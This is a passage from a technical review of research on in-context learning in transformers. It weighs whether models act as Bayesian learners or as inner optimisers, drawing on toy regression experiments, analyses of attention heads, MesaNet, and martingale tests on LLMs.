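Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran a larger version of this test. Each task was a list of eight weights. Before training, they drew a fixed set of M tasks from a standard normal distribution, and they called M the task diversity. Each training prompt gave up to 16 examples of one of these tasks, with new random inputs and noise with a variance of 0.25. They then tested the transformers on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

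They compared the transformer with two estimators, each of which is the exact Bayesian answer under a different prior. The memorising predictor knows the M training tasks and nothing else. It averages their weights, giving more influence to tasks that fit the examples:

w = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the i-th training task, Eᵢ is its total squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. The generalising predictor is ridge regression with penalty σ², which is the Bayesian answer when any task from the normal distribution is possible. The memorising predictor minimises the training loss at every level of diversity.

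With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor: it was about as accurate as possible on those tasks but inaccurate on new ones. With more training tasks, it did far better on new tasks than the memorising predictor and eventually matched ridge regression. But its error on the training tasks was then higher than the memorising predictor's, so training had not reached the solution with the lowest loss.

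More training on the same tasks ought to close that gap. Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of training prompts without adding tasks. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression, on both old and new tasks, and made the transformer worse at learning new tasks. With 2¹⁵ tasks or more, the extra data brought the predictions closer to ridge regression. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 (2¹⁴) and 32,768 (2¹⁵) tasks. Too little repetition doesn't explain the move towards ridge regression, since even the shortest of these training runs, with 128 million prompts, used each of 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times.

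Longer training gave the same threshold as larger batches. Raventós and colleagues tracked smaller models' distance from ridge regression throughout training. Below the threshold, this distance fell and then rose as the model began to memorise, while above it the distance kept falling, even over two million training steps.

The threshold grew surprisingly slowly as tasks became more complex, from roughly 2¹⁴ training tasks for inputs with eight components to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. A memorising predictor would need exponentially more tasks to cover the larger spaces of possible tasks. With about a million training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression as the number of components rose, while the memorising predictor fell further behind.

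The most relevant result for emergent abilities is the counterintuitive effect of model size. A small transformer with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, well below that of the main model, which had eight layers and vectors of 128 numbers. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the main model made no difference, so the effect may be limited to small models.

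If the training data contained 2¹³ tasks, which is above the small model's threshold but below the main model's, further training would make the small model better at new tasks and the main model worse at them. Increasing model size alone can therefore favour memorised tasks over new ones. An inner optimiser can explain what larger models gain only if their training data are also diverse enough to prevent this.

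### Can a broader prior save the Bayesian hypothesis?

Raventós and colleagues call the transformer non-Bayesian above the threshold because it departs from the best answer for its actual training data. A defender of the Bayesian hypothesis can reply that the model has a broader prior than the list of training tasks, since ridge regression is itself a Bayesian answer.

One version of this reply is that the model stores the training tasks imprecisely, each as a blurred region instead of a point. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing every training task in the memorising predictor with a normal distribution centred on it. Even with the amount of blurring that worked best on new tasks, the predictor did worse than the transformer. Imprecise storage of individual tasks is therefore not enough to explain the transformer's performance on new tasks.

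The idea that the model has learned the distribution of tasks is harder to reject, because thousands of tasks contain plenty of information about that distribution. When the experimenters drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the transformer learned the best estimator for that distribution instead. An inner optimiser that always used the same penalty would not have done so. This result favours the Bayesian description, although training could also have installed an optimiser with a suitable penalty.

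If researchers can choose the prior after seeing the results, the hypothesis can explain both failure on new tasks, by assuming a narrow prior, and success, by assuming a broad one. It becomes testable again if the prior is set independently of the model's behaviour. In these experiments, the researchers drew the tasks themselves, so they could calculate the right answer under either prior beforehand. Nobody can do this for language models, because there is no agreed way to divide web text into tasks, let alone describe the distribution behind them. Researchers can still test requirements that hold under every prior, such as coherence between successive predictions, or change the prior deliberately and measure the model's response.

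It is also unclear why a model would use the broader prior. A Bayesian who knew the distribution of tasks but also remembered the training tasks would use the list of training tasks, because it predicts the training data better. If a model uses the broader prior instead, something must make the list harder to learn or use.

### Fit against complexity

According to Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, the cost is complexity. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task and on predicting draws from urns with different mixtures of balls. In all three settings, the models mostly behaved like either the memorising or the generalising predictor, or like a mixture of the two. Wurgaft and colleagues then applied Bayes' theorem a second time, to training itself. The log odds in favour of memorising are

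γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average loss. C is the penalty for the extra complexity of the memorising predictor, and α and γ describe how quickly training accumulates evidence. A positive total favours memorising. The model's prediction is then an average of the two predictors' answers, weighted by these odds.

For an illustration with invented numbers, let α be 0.5, γΔL be 0.1 and C be 10.

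| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Penalty | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 10 | 99.3% |

The model generalises at first because the penalty outweighs the evidence, and it memorises later. If more tasks doubled the penalty without changing ΔL, the switch would come after 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. In practice, more tasks also make the two predictors more alike, which reduces ΔL and delays the switch further. With enough tasks, the switch comes after any practical training run would have ended, which accounts for the apparent threshold.

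Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data and measuring the size of the result. They raised that size to a power β, which they fitted along with α and γ. They fitted only these three numbers to each set of 11 training runs, and the formula predicted the transformers' answers very well, including for combinations of task diversity and training time not used in the fitting. In regression, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the answers. This test is much better than choosing a prior after the fact, because the hypothesis could have failed it.

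The match is weaker for three of the classification conditions, where a good fit required multiplying the estimated code size of the generalising predictor by five. The formula also covers only prompts from the training tasks. Because it compares answers, it does not show how the network computes them. A transformer could match the formula perfectly and still use gradient descent whenever it generalises.

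Model size affects the penalty. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feedforward blocks, the models memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. In the example above, halving the penalty would make the switch happen at 2,500 steps instead of 10,000. The width experiment supports the finding that extra capacity can favour memorised tasks, and extends it beyond regression.

Wurgaft and colleagues also say they have refuted the claim that, past the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to ridge regression, but "refuted" seems too strong. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer approached both predictors but approached the memorising one faster, so on a relative measure it was moving towards memorisation. Raventós and colleagues had based their claim on the distance from ridge regression alone, so both observations can be correct. The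 runs with the most tasks never reversed, and the prediction that they eventually would is an extrapolation. Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula implies that the wait can become practically infinite once the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

### What sets the threshold

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived the exact threshold for a simplified layer of linear attention. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with it. They measured generalisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. Let κ be the number of training tasks divided by the number of input components. With very long prompts and plentiful training data, the gap is proportional to 1 − κ for κ below 1 and zero above it, so the threshold is one training task per input component. This makes sense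 because, with fewer tasks than components, 1 − κ is the share of directions that the training tasks leave unexplored.

With shorter prompts, the gap shrinks more gradually, in proportion to 1/κ. The number of tasks the memorising predictor needs to reach a given error on new tasks grows exponentially with the number of components, so even a single linear layer generalises far more efficiently than the memorising predictor can.

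But for inputs with eight components, this theory puts the threshold at eight tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found it above 16,000. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, identify the main difference, which is that a linear layer cannot represent the memorising predictor and so can never switch to it. The theory describes how many tasks a model needs to learn a general rule, not how many are needed to stop a more capable model from abandoning the rule later. Lu and colleagues also trained softmax transformers with feedforward blocks, and the gap again fell towards zero at fewer than one task per component. However, those models had only 4,000 to 64,000 distinct training prompts and may not have seen enough data to memorise.

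Cagnetta and Christensen worked out when each solution should appear in a simple model of text. Every document has one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for the K words in the vocabulary. The general solution is to count. After t words, the probability of a given next word is

(number of times it has occurred + 1) / (t + K)

With a vocabulary of four words, a word that makes up five of the first eight has a probability of 6/12, or 0.5. This rule works for any topic, and the amount of data a model needs to learn it doesn't depend on D. Alternatively, the model can learn the topics themselves and infer which one the document has. The topics have roughly D × K parameters, and the model needs more training words than that to learn them.

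With 32 words in the vocabulary, 512 topics and 128 words per document, specialisation begins at around 128 documents. Doubling the number of topics doubles this threshold but leaves the counting rule as easy to learn as before. These predictions use no fitted constants, and one-layer transformers followed them closely. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a model inevitably loses general in-context learning as its training data grow, unless something limits its parameters or training. They also object to the word "memorising", because the specialised model stores topics, not documents. Their objection is fair, since recognising a known topic in a new document is a useful kind of generalisation. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces a similar contrast during training. With few tasks, the test loss rises while the training loss falls, but with many tasks both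 fall.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined whether a model's size can prevent specialisation. They trained two-layer transformers on data from a fixed number of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised them before it could learn the general rule. With more, it learned the general rule but later switched to memorising, and the switch took longer as the number of chains increased. By extrapolation, they estimate that above about 7,000 chains the model would never switch.

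They traced the lower threshold to a race between circuits. Slowing the development of the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the model to memorise raised it tenfold. The upper threshold appears to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, it rose approximately exponentially with the length of the vector that encodes the task. It fell by a factor of ten when they removed a hidden layer from the feedforward block that reads this vector. A larger model should therefore need more varied data to avoid specialising.

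The memorising circuit averages information from the whole prompt into a function vector, an internal vector that encodes which task the prompt shows. When the researchers moved this vector from one prompt into another, the model made predictions for the first prompt's chain. Linear decoders indicated that the vector encodes the posterior over tasks, so the mechanism is literally Bayesian. The general circuit is an induction head, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. It learns new chains from the prompt without fitting a temporary model by reducing an error, so general in-context learning can exist without an inner optimiser.

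### Tests that could separate them

Success on new tasks leaves several explanations open, so other tests have to examine how a model reaches its answer. One such test changes the order of the examples. If a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 4), a Bayesian learner with a standard normal prior and unit noise estimates the weight as 6/3, or 2, in either order. An optimiser that starts from zero and takes a step of size 0.5 on one example at a time reaches 2.5 if the pair with the target 4 comes last, and 2 if it comes first. But an optimiser that uses all the examples in every step also gives the same estimate in either order, and a Bayesian learner that allows for the task changing partway through a prompt should give later examples more weight. An effect of order is therefore evidence against a simple Bayesian learner, but the absence of an effect does little to distinguish the two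 hypotheses.

Changing the prior is a more promising test, provided that one measures how the response depends on the number of examples and on depth. If the task with weight 1 in the earlier training data becomes nine times as common as the task with weight 2.5, the Bayesian estimate after the single example (1, 2) drops from 1.89 to 1.21. After all three examples, it drops only from 2.49 to 2.43. An optimiser can show a similar effect if training sets its starting point to the average task, which moves from 1.75 to 1.15. Four steps on the doubling prompt reduce this difference of 0.6 to 0.05, close to the Bayesian shift of 0.06. Eight steps reduce it to 0.004, while the Bayesian shift stays at 0.06 however large the model is.

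A plain optimiser's starting point and step size also capture only the average and spread of the training tasks. Changing the distribution's shape, for example by adding a second peak, should change a Bayesian learner's behaviour in ways that a plain optimiser can't reproduce.

A model's sensitivity to its training distribution is weak evidence for deciding between the two hypotheses. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error of a linear attention layer when the test tasks come from a different distribution. Even this simple layer, which is close to the one-step gradient descent construction, adapts to the training distribution. When test tasks depended on directions that had mattered little in training, adding more training tasks sometimes raised the error, probably because the layer learned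 more precisely which directions it could ignore. A measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks also predicted the errors of nonlinear transformers. Tests on new tasks therefore need to control for how unusual the tasks are, as well as whether they appeared in training.

The remaining tests involve measurements inside the network. In an optimiser, the error should fall from layer to layer, and more slowly when the prompt has flat directions. A Bayesian learner that recognises tasks should improve mainly once it has combined enough evidence, although it may also narrow down a hierarchy of tasks over several layers, as in Raj and Reddy's experiments. A better test would vary the flat directions while keeping the possible tasks the same, then vary the possible tasks while keeping the flat directions the same.

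Removing a layer from a repetitive optimiser should remove about one step. On the doubling prompt, five steps of size 0.1 leave 4.3% of the error and four leave 8.1%, whichever step is removed. A circuit like the one Gibson and colleagues found should instead fail if it loses the layer that pools the evidence or the one that reads the result. The prediction for the optimiser is weaker if its layers use different step sizes, because each layer may then handle prompts that the others can't.

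The table gives predictions for an optimiser that runs plain gradient descent and a Bayesian learner whose prior comes from its training tasks, except where noted.

| Test | Bayesian learner | Inner optimiser | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks outside the training set | Fails with a fixed list of tasks, succeeds with a broad prior | Succeeds if its features can express the task | Bayesian: stores more tasks, so new ones may get harder unless the data are more varied. Optimiser: fits new tasks more closely |
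| Order of examples | No effect if the examples are interchangeable | No effect if every step uses all examples; otherwise later ones count for more | Bayesian: any effect shrinks. Optimiser: an effect persists unless the steps get smaller |
| Changed prior | Answers shift by a calculable amount that fades with more examples | Answers shift through the starting point and step size | Bayesian: the shift approaches the calculated amount. Optimiser: the effect of the starting point disappears |
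| Error by layer | Falls mainly when the model has pooled the evidence | Falls steadily, but slowly for flat directions | Bayesian: extra layers soon stop helping. Optimiser: they keep helping on prompts with flat directions |
| Removal of layers | Fails without the layers that pool or read the evidence | Loses about one step for each layer removed | Bayesian: a few layers remain essential. Optimiser: each layer matters less |

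## Do real language models contain an inner optimiser?

The evidence for an inner optimiser is much weaker for pretrained language models than for toy transformers. In the toy experiments, researchers chose the regression problem and could compare the trained weights with a hand-built solution. In the prompt about Einstein and Gandhi, it isn't clear what the inputs, targets and errors would be. A toy prompt also contains everything the model needs to work out the answer, but completing "Marie Curie was" requires a fact from pretraining, and the examples mainly show which kind of fact to give. Some readers nevertheless treated the toy results as results about GPT.

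### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the case for real models. Their argument starts with an attention head that reads a few-shot prompt. Without the softmax, the head's output is

(W₀ + ΔW)q, where ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Here q is the query vector of the current token, and vᵢ and kᵢ are the value and key of the i-th token in the examples. Each product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix. W₀ is the same kind of sum over the tokens of the question, so the head would use W₀ alone if the prompt had no examples. The examples therefore affect the output just as adding ΔW to a weight matrix would.

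Gradient descent on a linear layer also changes the layer's matrix by a sum of such products, Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is a training input and eᵢ is the error signal for the layer's output. Dai and colleagues match the values in attention with these error signals and call them "meta-gradients". They conclude that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task.)

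The algebra is correct, but it holds whether or not the values are errors. In the doubling prompt, the keys are 1, 2 and 3. With the temporary weight at zero, the error signals are 2, 4 and 6. Multiplying each key by its error signal and adding the results gives 28, which moves the weight towards the right answer. Suppose the head's values were instead 3, −5 and 0, which are unrelated to the targets. The sum would be −7 and the weight would move the wrong way, but this would still be a weight update under the formula.

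Every linear attention layer takes a gradient step on some loss. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss is −vᵀWk, which falls as the matrix W maps each key more strongly onto its value. Even a layer with random weights takes such a step, so describing a layer this way can't distinguish a model that learns from its prompt from one that doesn't. The toy construction is more specific because its weights have to turn each value into an error, and the trained toy layers had such weights.

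### In-context learning compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six classification tasks: four on sentiment, one on news topics and one on whether a text supports a statement. They either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and then asked the questions with no examples in the prompt. To make the two methods comparable, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, in the same order as in the prompt.

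They measured the resemblance in four ways. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Measure (average over the six tasks) | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected, share that in-context learning also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
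| Cosine similarity of attention weights within the question | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random weights |

Most of these similarities are above the baseline but small. A rank correlation of 0.2 means that the two conditions rank 60% of token pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated rankings.

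The high percentages in the first row are weaker evidence than they look. On one sentiment task, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples and 92.7% with them, so the examples must have corrected at least three quarters of its mistakes. They would probably have corrected most of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected, even if the two methods had nothing in common.

Random changes are also a weak baseline. A random change usually makes a network worse, while fine-tuning and in-context learning both make it better at the same task. Two helpful changes will probably have something in common, whatever produced them. The scores also mean little, because Gilad Deutch and colleagues showed in 2023 that even untrained models, which cannot learn in context, reached comparable ones. Some of the similarities that Dai and colleagues list follow from their own design, such as using the same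 examples in the same order and acting through keys and values.

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that information flows between layers differently in fine-tuning and in-context learning. Fine-tuning computes the error at the output and passes it back through the network, so the change to layer 5 depends on every layer above it. In a forward pass, layer 5 finishes before layer 6 starts, so in-context learning can't reproduce ordinary fine-tuning exactly. Each layer could still reduce its own error, and in 2023 von Oswald and colleagues described their toy optimisers as local in this sense. Deutch and colleagues found that gradient descent resembled in-context learning more closely when each layer's update didn't depend on the layers above it.

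In-context learning was also more accurate than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin. On the same sentiment task, the larger model scored 95.0% with examples in the prompt and 76.9% after fine-tuning. If in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, it works much better than the explicit fine-tuning to which Dai and colleagues compared it.

Dai and colleagues also tried to improve attention with momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent that carries part of the earlier steps over into the next one. They trained two models with 350 million parameters, one ordinary and one that added a running average of the value vectors to its attention output. The modified model averaged 54.7% on six few-shot tasks, against 51.9% for the ordinary model, and predicted text slightly better. But the running average also gives recent tokens more influence, and they cite earlier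 work in which a similar bias helped language models, so an improvement was likely with or without an inner optimiser.

### Objections from LLaMA and GPT-J

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the toy work shows only that some transformer weights perform gradient descent on a prompt. This would explain language models only if pretraining on ordinary text produced such weights. They argue that the toy work offers little evidence that it does, partly because the toy models were trained on exactly the kind of task they were then tested on. The 2023 experiments on next-token prediction weaken this objection, since those models learned regression without training on it, but their artificial sequences of vectors were still very different from text.

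Shen and colleagues then compared the toy construction with LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In a construction of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, but LLaMA has far fewer entries close to zero. This is a poor test, because the number of zeros depends on how a network stores its information. Suppose a token holds an input x and a target y. A key matrix that picks out x has the entries 1 and 0. If the token instead stores x + y and x − y, the entries that recover x are ½ and ½, so none are zero, but the layer makes the same predictions.

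They also tracked GPT-J, another language model, during part of its training. Its few-shot accuracy on news topics barely changed while its weights kept changing, so no single set of weights can be necessary for in-context learning. That seems right, but many sets of weights can implement the same algorithm.

They also object that the construction divides by the number of examples, which varies from prompt to prompt, so fixed weights can't supply it. Softmax attention can avoid this problem by letting the step size adapt to the prompt, as in the one-layer classifier of Dragutinović and colleagues.

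Their argument from the order of the examples is stronger. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must have the same effect on both. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues put eight examples of news classification in ten orders and measured how much LLaMA's output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, even when the researchers fine-tuned with SGD and Adam, two variants of gradient descent whose results can depend on order.

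So LLaMA's few-shot predictions can't come from averaged gradient descent alone. An inner optimiser could still be part of the process. The model processes each example using only that example and the ones before it, so order could change the features that the optimiser works with, even if the optimiser itself treats all examples equally.

Finally, Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning on four tasks, with one to eight examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA for 200 passes through the examples. In some runs they updated only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer, where the toy work hinted the temporary model might be. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between in-context runs with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data, reaching 42% accuracy on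 news topics with eight examples and 69% with 512.

But in most cases, fine-tuned models that differed only in learning rate and length of training also shared few of their top tokens, so by this standard two runs of gradient descent would not count as the same algorithm.

A more basic problem with both comparisons is that fine-tuning changes the network's weights to reduce its loss on text, while an inner optimiser would train a temporary model with its own inputs and loss. The results could therefore differ even if a language model contains an inner optimiser, or be similar even if it doesn't. This means Shen and colleagues' evidence counts mainly against Dai and colleagues' idea of implicit fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every subset of LLaMA's weights for a hidden temporary model, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

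### Induction heads

When researchers looked inside language models, they found other mechanisms. One is the induction head, which relies on a head in an earlier layer to perform the same binding step as in the toy models. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the induction head makes "Curie" more likely as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the head can complete sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing for this ability on repeated sequences of random tokens.

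"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, with some heads matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. Two experiments gave causal evidence for this in small models. Removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. When a change to the architecture made the heads form at a different point in training, the sudden improvement in in-context learning moved to that point too.

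"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence that induction heads account for in-context learning in large models as mainly correlational. The heads form at the same early point in training at which the model gains most of its advantage in predicting late tokens over early ones. That advantage barely changes with model size, so it gives no reason to credit induction heads with the new abilities of larger models.

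In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that an induction head is a special case of gradient descent. This is exactly true in a simple case where every word has a vector of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, and the temporary model predicts the next word from the current one. Starting from zero, one gradient step adds up the products of the next word's vector and the current word's vector for all neighbouring pairs in the text. When the model applies this sum to "Marie", only the pairs that begin with "Marie" contribute, and the result is "Curie".

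Calling this gradient descent adds little, because the head finishes its lookup in one step without having to correct an error. The two mechanisms also give different answers for numerical inputs. For a query of 4 in the doubling prompt, an induction head would favour the example with the input 3 and copy its answer, 6. Averaging several answers could not take it above 6, whereas repeated gradient steps approach 8.

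In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues drew a similar contrast between induction heads, which need a sharply selective softmax, and the later layers of their toy transformers, which were nearly linear, as least squares requires. They did not measure this in a large language model. Prediction from similar cases also gets worse as the inputs gain more components, because close matches become rare. The error of regularised least squares hardly changes as long as the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of components.

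### The heads that carry the task

In larger models, few-shot learning depends mainly on a different kind of head. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads in GPT-J whose outputs carry information about the task in the prompt. These heads attend most strongly to the answers in the examples. Some of them also behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

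In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming the capital of a country. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. A head scored higher the more this replacement raised the probability of the correct answer.

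In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on this score included none of the top 2% of induction heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing all the strongest induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. This may have misled earlier studies. To avoid this problem, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top heads of one kind while removing heads of the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks, most of which they had not used to find the heads, with ten examples per prompt.

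In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the difference between the effects of removing the two kinds grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had about the same effect.

The results were different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from their different measures of in-context learning. Induction heads help a model predict long texts, while function-vector heads help it pick up a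 task from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. Many induction heads became function-vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, large models may need induction heads during training even though they hardly need them afterwards for few-shot tasks.

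Function vectors fit the idea that a model recognises a task, because a vector averaged over many prompts can make the model perform the task even when the examples in a new prompt no longer show it. But an optimiser could also store the weights of its temporary model in such a vector, and different prompts for the same task would then produce similar vectors. The small number of important attention heads is slightly better evidence against an optimiser that takes one step in every layer, because such an optimiser would spread the work more evenly.

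Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, narrowed down where a model holds information about the task. They gave the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all showed the same relation, and corrupted versions whose examples no longer fitted together. They then copied part of the model's internal state from the intact prompt to the corrupted one. Copying 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the others restored none. When they copied these dimensions from a prompt with a different relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation. Copying random sets of the same number of dimensions had little effect.

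This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on a compact representation of the task, at least for tasks of this kind. It doesn't show how the model arrives at that representation. Tang and colleagues derived their prediction from ridge regression, but they note that the same estimate is also the mean of a Bayesian posterior, so both hypotheses can explain why so few dimensions represent the task. To detect an optimiser, one would have to follow those 70 or so numbers from layer to layer and check whether they approach their final values in steps that reduce an error.

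### Building an optimiser into a language model

Another approach is to build an inner optimiser into a model and see whether it helps. If ordinary attention layers need many steps to approximate least squares, a layer that solves the problem exactly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer in 2023 and called it the mesa-layer. At every token, it finds the matrix W that minimises

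½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + ½λ‖W‖²

over the tokens so far, where λ sets the penalty on large weights. It then outputs Wq. This is ridge regression, so in the doubling prompt a single mesa-layer with a λ of 1 would find the familiar weight of 1.87.

On von Oswald and colleagues' artificial sequences, a model with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer did better than a softmax transformer with seven layers. The results on text were less clear. They trained small language models with softmax in the first layer and mesa-layers after it. These models predicted text better than models with linear attention in place of the mesa-layers. With two layers, they roughly matched ordinary transformers, but with four they did worse. Von Oswald and colleagues say this suggests that ordinary transformers might contain an inner optimiser, but isn't enough to show that they do.

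The original mesa-layer was too slow for larger models because it had to process tokens one after another. MesaNet solves this problem by finding W with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative method that converges quickly. Unlike the original, it can also gradually reduce the weight of older tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained versions with up to 1 billion parameters and compared them with a transformer and several recurrent models, which carry forward a fixed-size summary instead of keeping every earlier token. All the models had the same overall design and training data. DeltaNet, one of the recurrent models, takes a single gradient step for each new token, so comparing it with MesaNet shows how much it helps to solve the inner problem fully.

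The table gives accuracy in per cent for models with 1 billion parameters. Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet that can forget.

| Model | Reasoning over longer text, no examples | Recalling information from the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

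MesaNet's better inner optimiser brought small gains over the other recurrent models on all three kinds of task. MesaNet also beat the transformer at unscrambling words, though not at few-shot translation. The two models predicted text about equally well on average, but MesaNet did better on early tokens and the transformer did better on later ones.

The transformer may have a large lead in recall because it keeps every earlier token, while MesaNet compresses them into matrices of fixed size. Looking up exact details is therefore an important part of how transformers use a prompt, and a least-squares fit does this poorly. Even if ordinary transformers contain an inner optimiser, it can't account for everything they learn from context.

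Because MesaNet's optimiser is explicit, researchers can change the number of steps it takes. The main models used 30 steps in each layer during training. When von Oswald and colleagues reduced the number of steps for all heads at test time, predictions got worse, especially for later tokens. In each layer, only one or two heads had problems that became harder to solve as the text got longer. When the researchers let each head stop once its solution was accurate enough, the average fell to about nine steps with no loss of performance. The extra steps therefore matter only for some heads, mainly in long texts, and they make MesaNet use more computation than the other recurrent models.

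MesaNet's accuracy at unscrambling words also improved more with size than the transformer's. Between 400 million and 1 billion parameters, MesaNet's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 10.1%, while the transformer's rose from 6.0% to 7.0%. This is only a hint that a model with a good inner optimiser benefits more from growth, because the comparison covers just two sizes and the scores are low.

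## Do real language models update like Bayesian learners?

Bayes' theorem can predict most of a language model's behaviour even if the model only comes close to exact Bayesian inference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a Bayesian model can help researchers understand a system that only approximates Bayesian inference, and that it is useful to know where the two differ. It therefore matters whether a study tests for exact Bayesian inference, measures how close a language model comes to it, or only looks for a resemblance, such as growing certainty as examples accumulate.

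### Predictions that should not drift

Nobody knows the right prior for ordinary text, so Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a rule that holds under every prior. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. Suppose a Bayesian learner samples further flips from its own predictions and adds them to the data. Its prediction must stay the same on average, because the sampled flips contain no new information. This is called the martingale property:

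P(flip n + 1 is heads | first n flips) = P(flip n + k is heads | first n flips), for every k

A learner with a uniform prior that has seen three heads in four flips gives heads a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. Suppose it samples the next flip from its own prediction and updates on the result. Two thirds of the time it samples heads, and its prediction rises to 5/7. Otherwise it samples tails, and its prediction falls to 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before. A learner that moved to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails would average 0.7, so it would become more confident of heads on average without any new evidence.

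Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt described the flips as independent tosses of one coin and listed 20, 50 or 100 of them. The coin's chance of heads was 30%, 50% or 70%. For each setting, a model generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the data. The researchers compared the first half of the continuations with the second half, and checked whether a sampled flip was as strongly related to distant flips as to the next one. They also ran an exact Bayesian learner through the same procedure to estimate how much variation to expect by chance.

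With short continuations, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Models left the range more often with long continuations. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B generated continuations ten times as long as the data, their predictions kept drifting towards heads.

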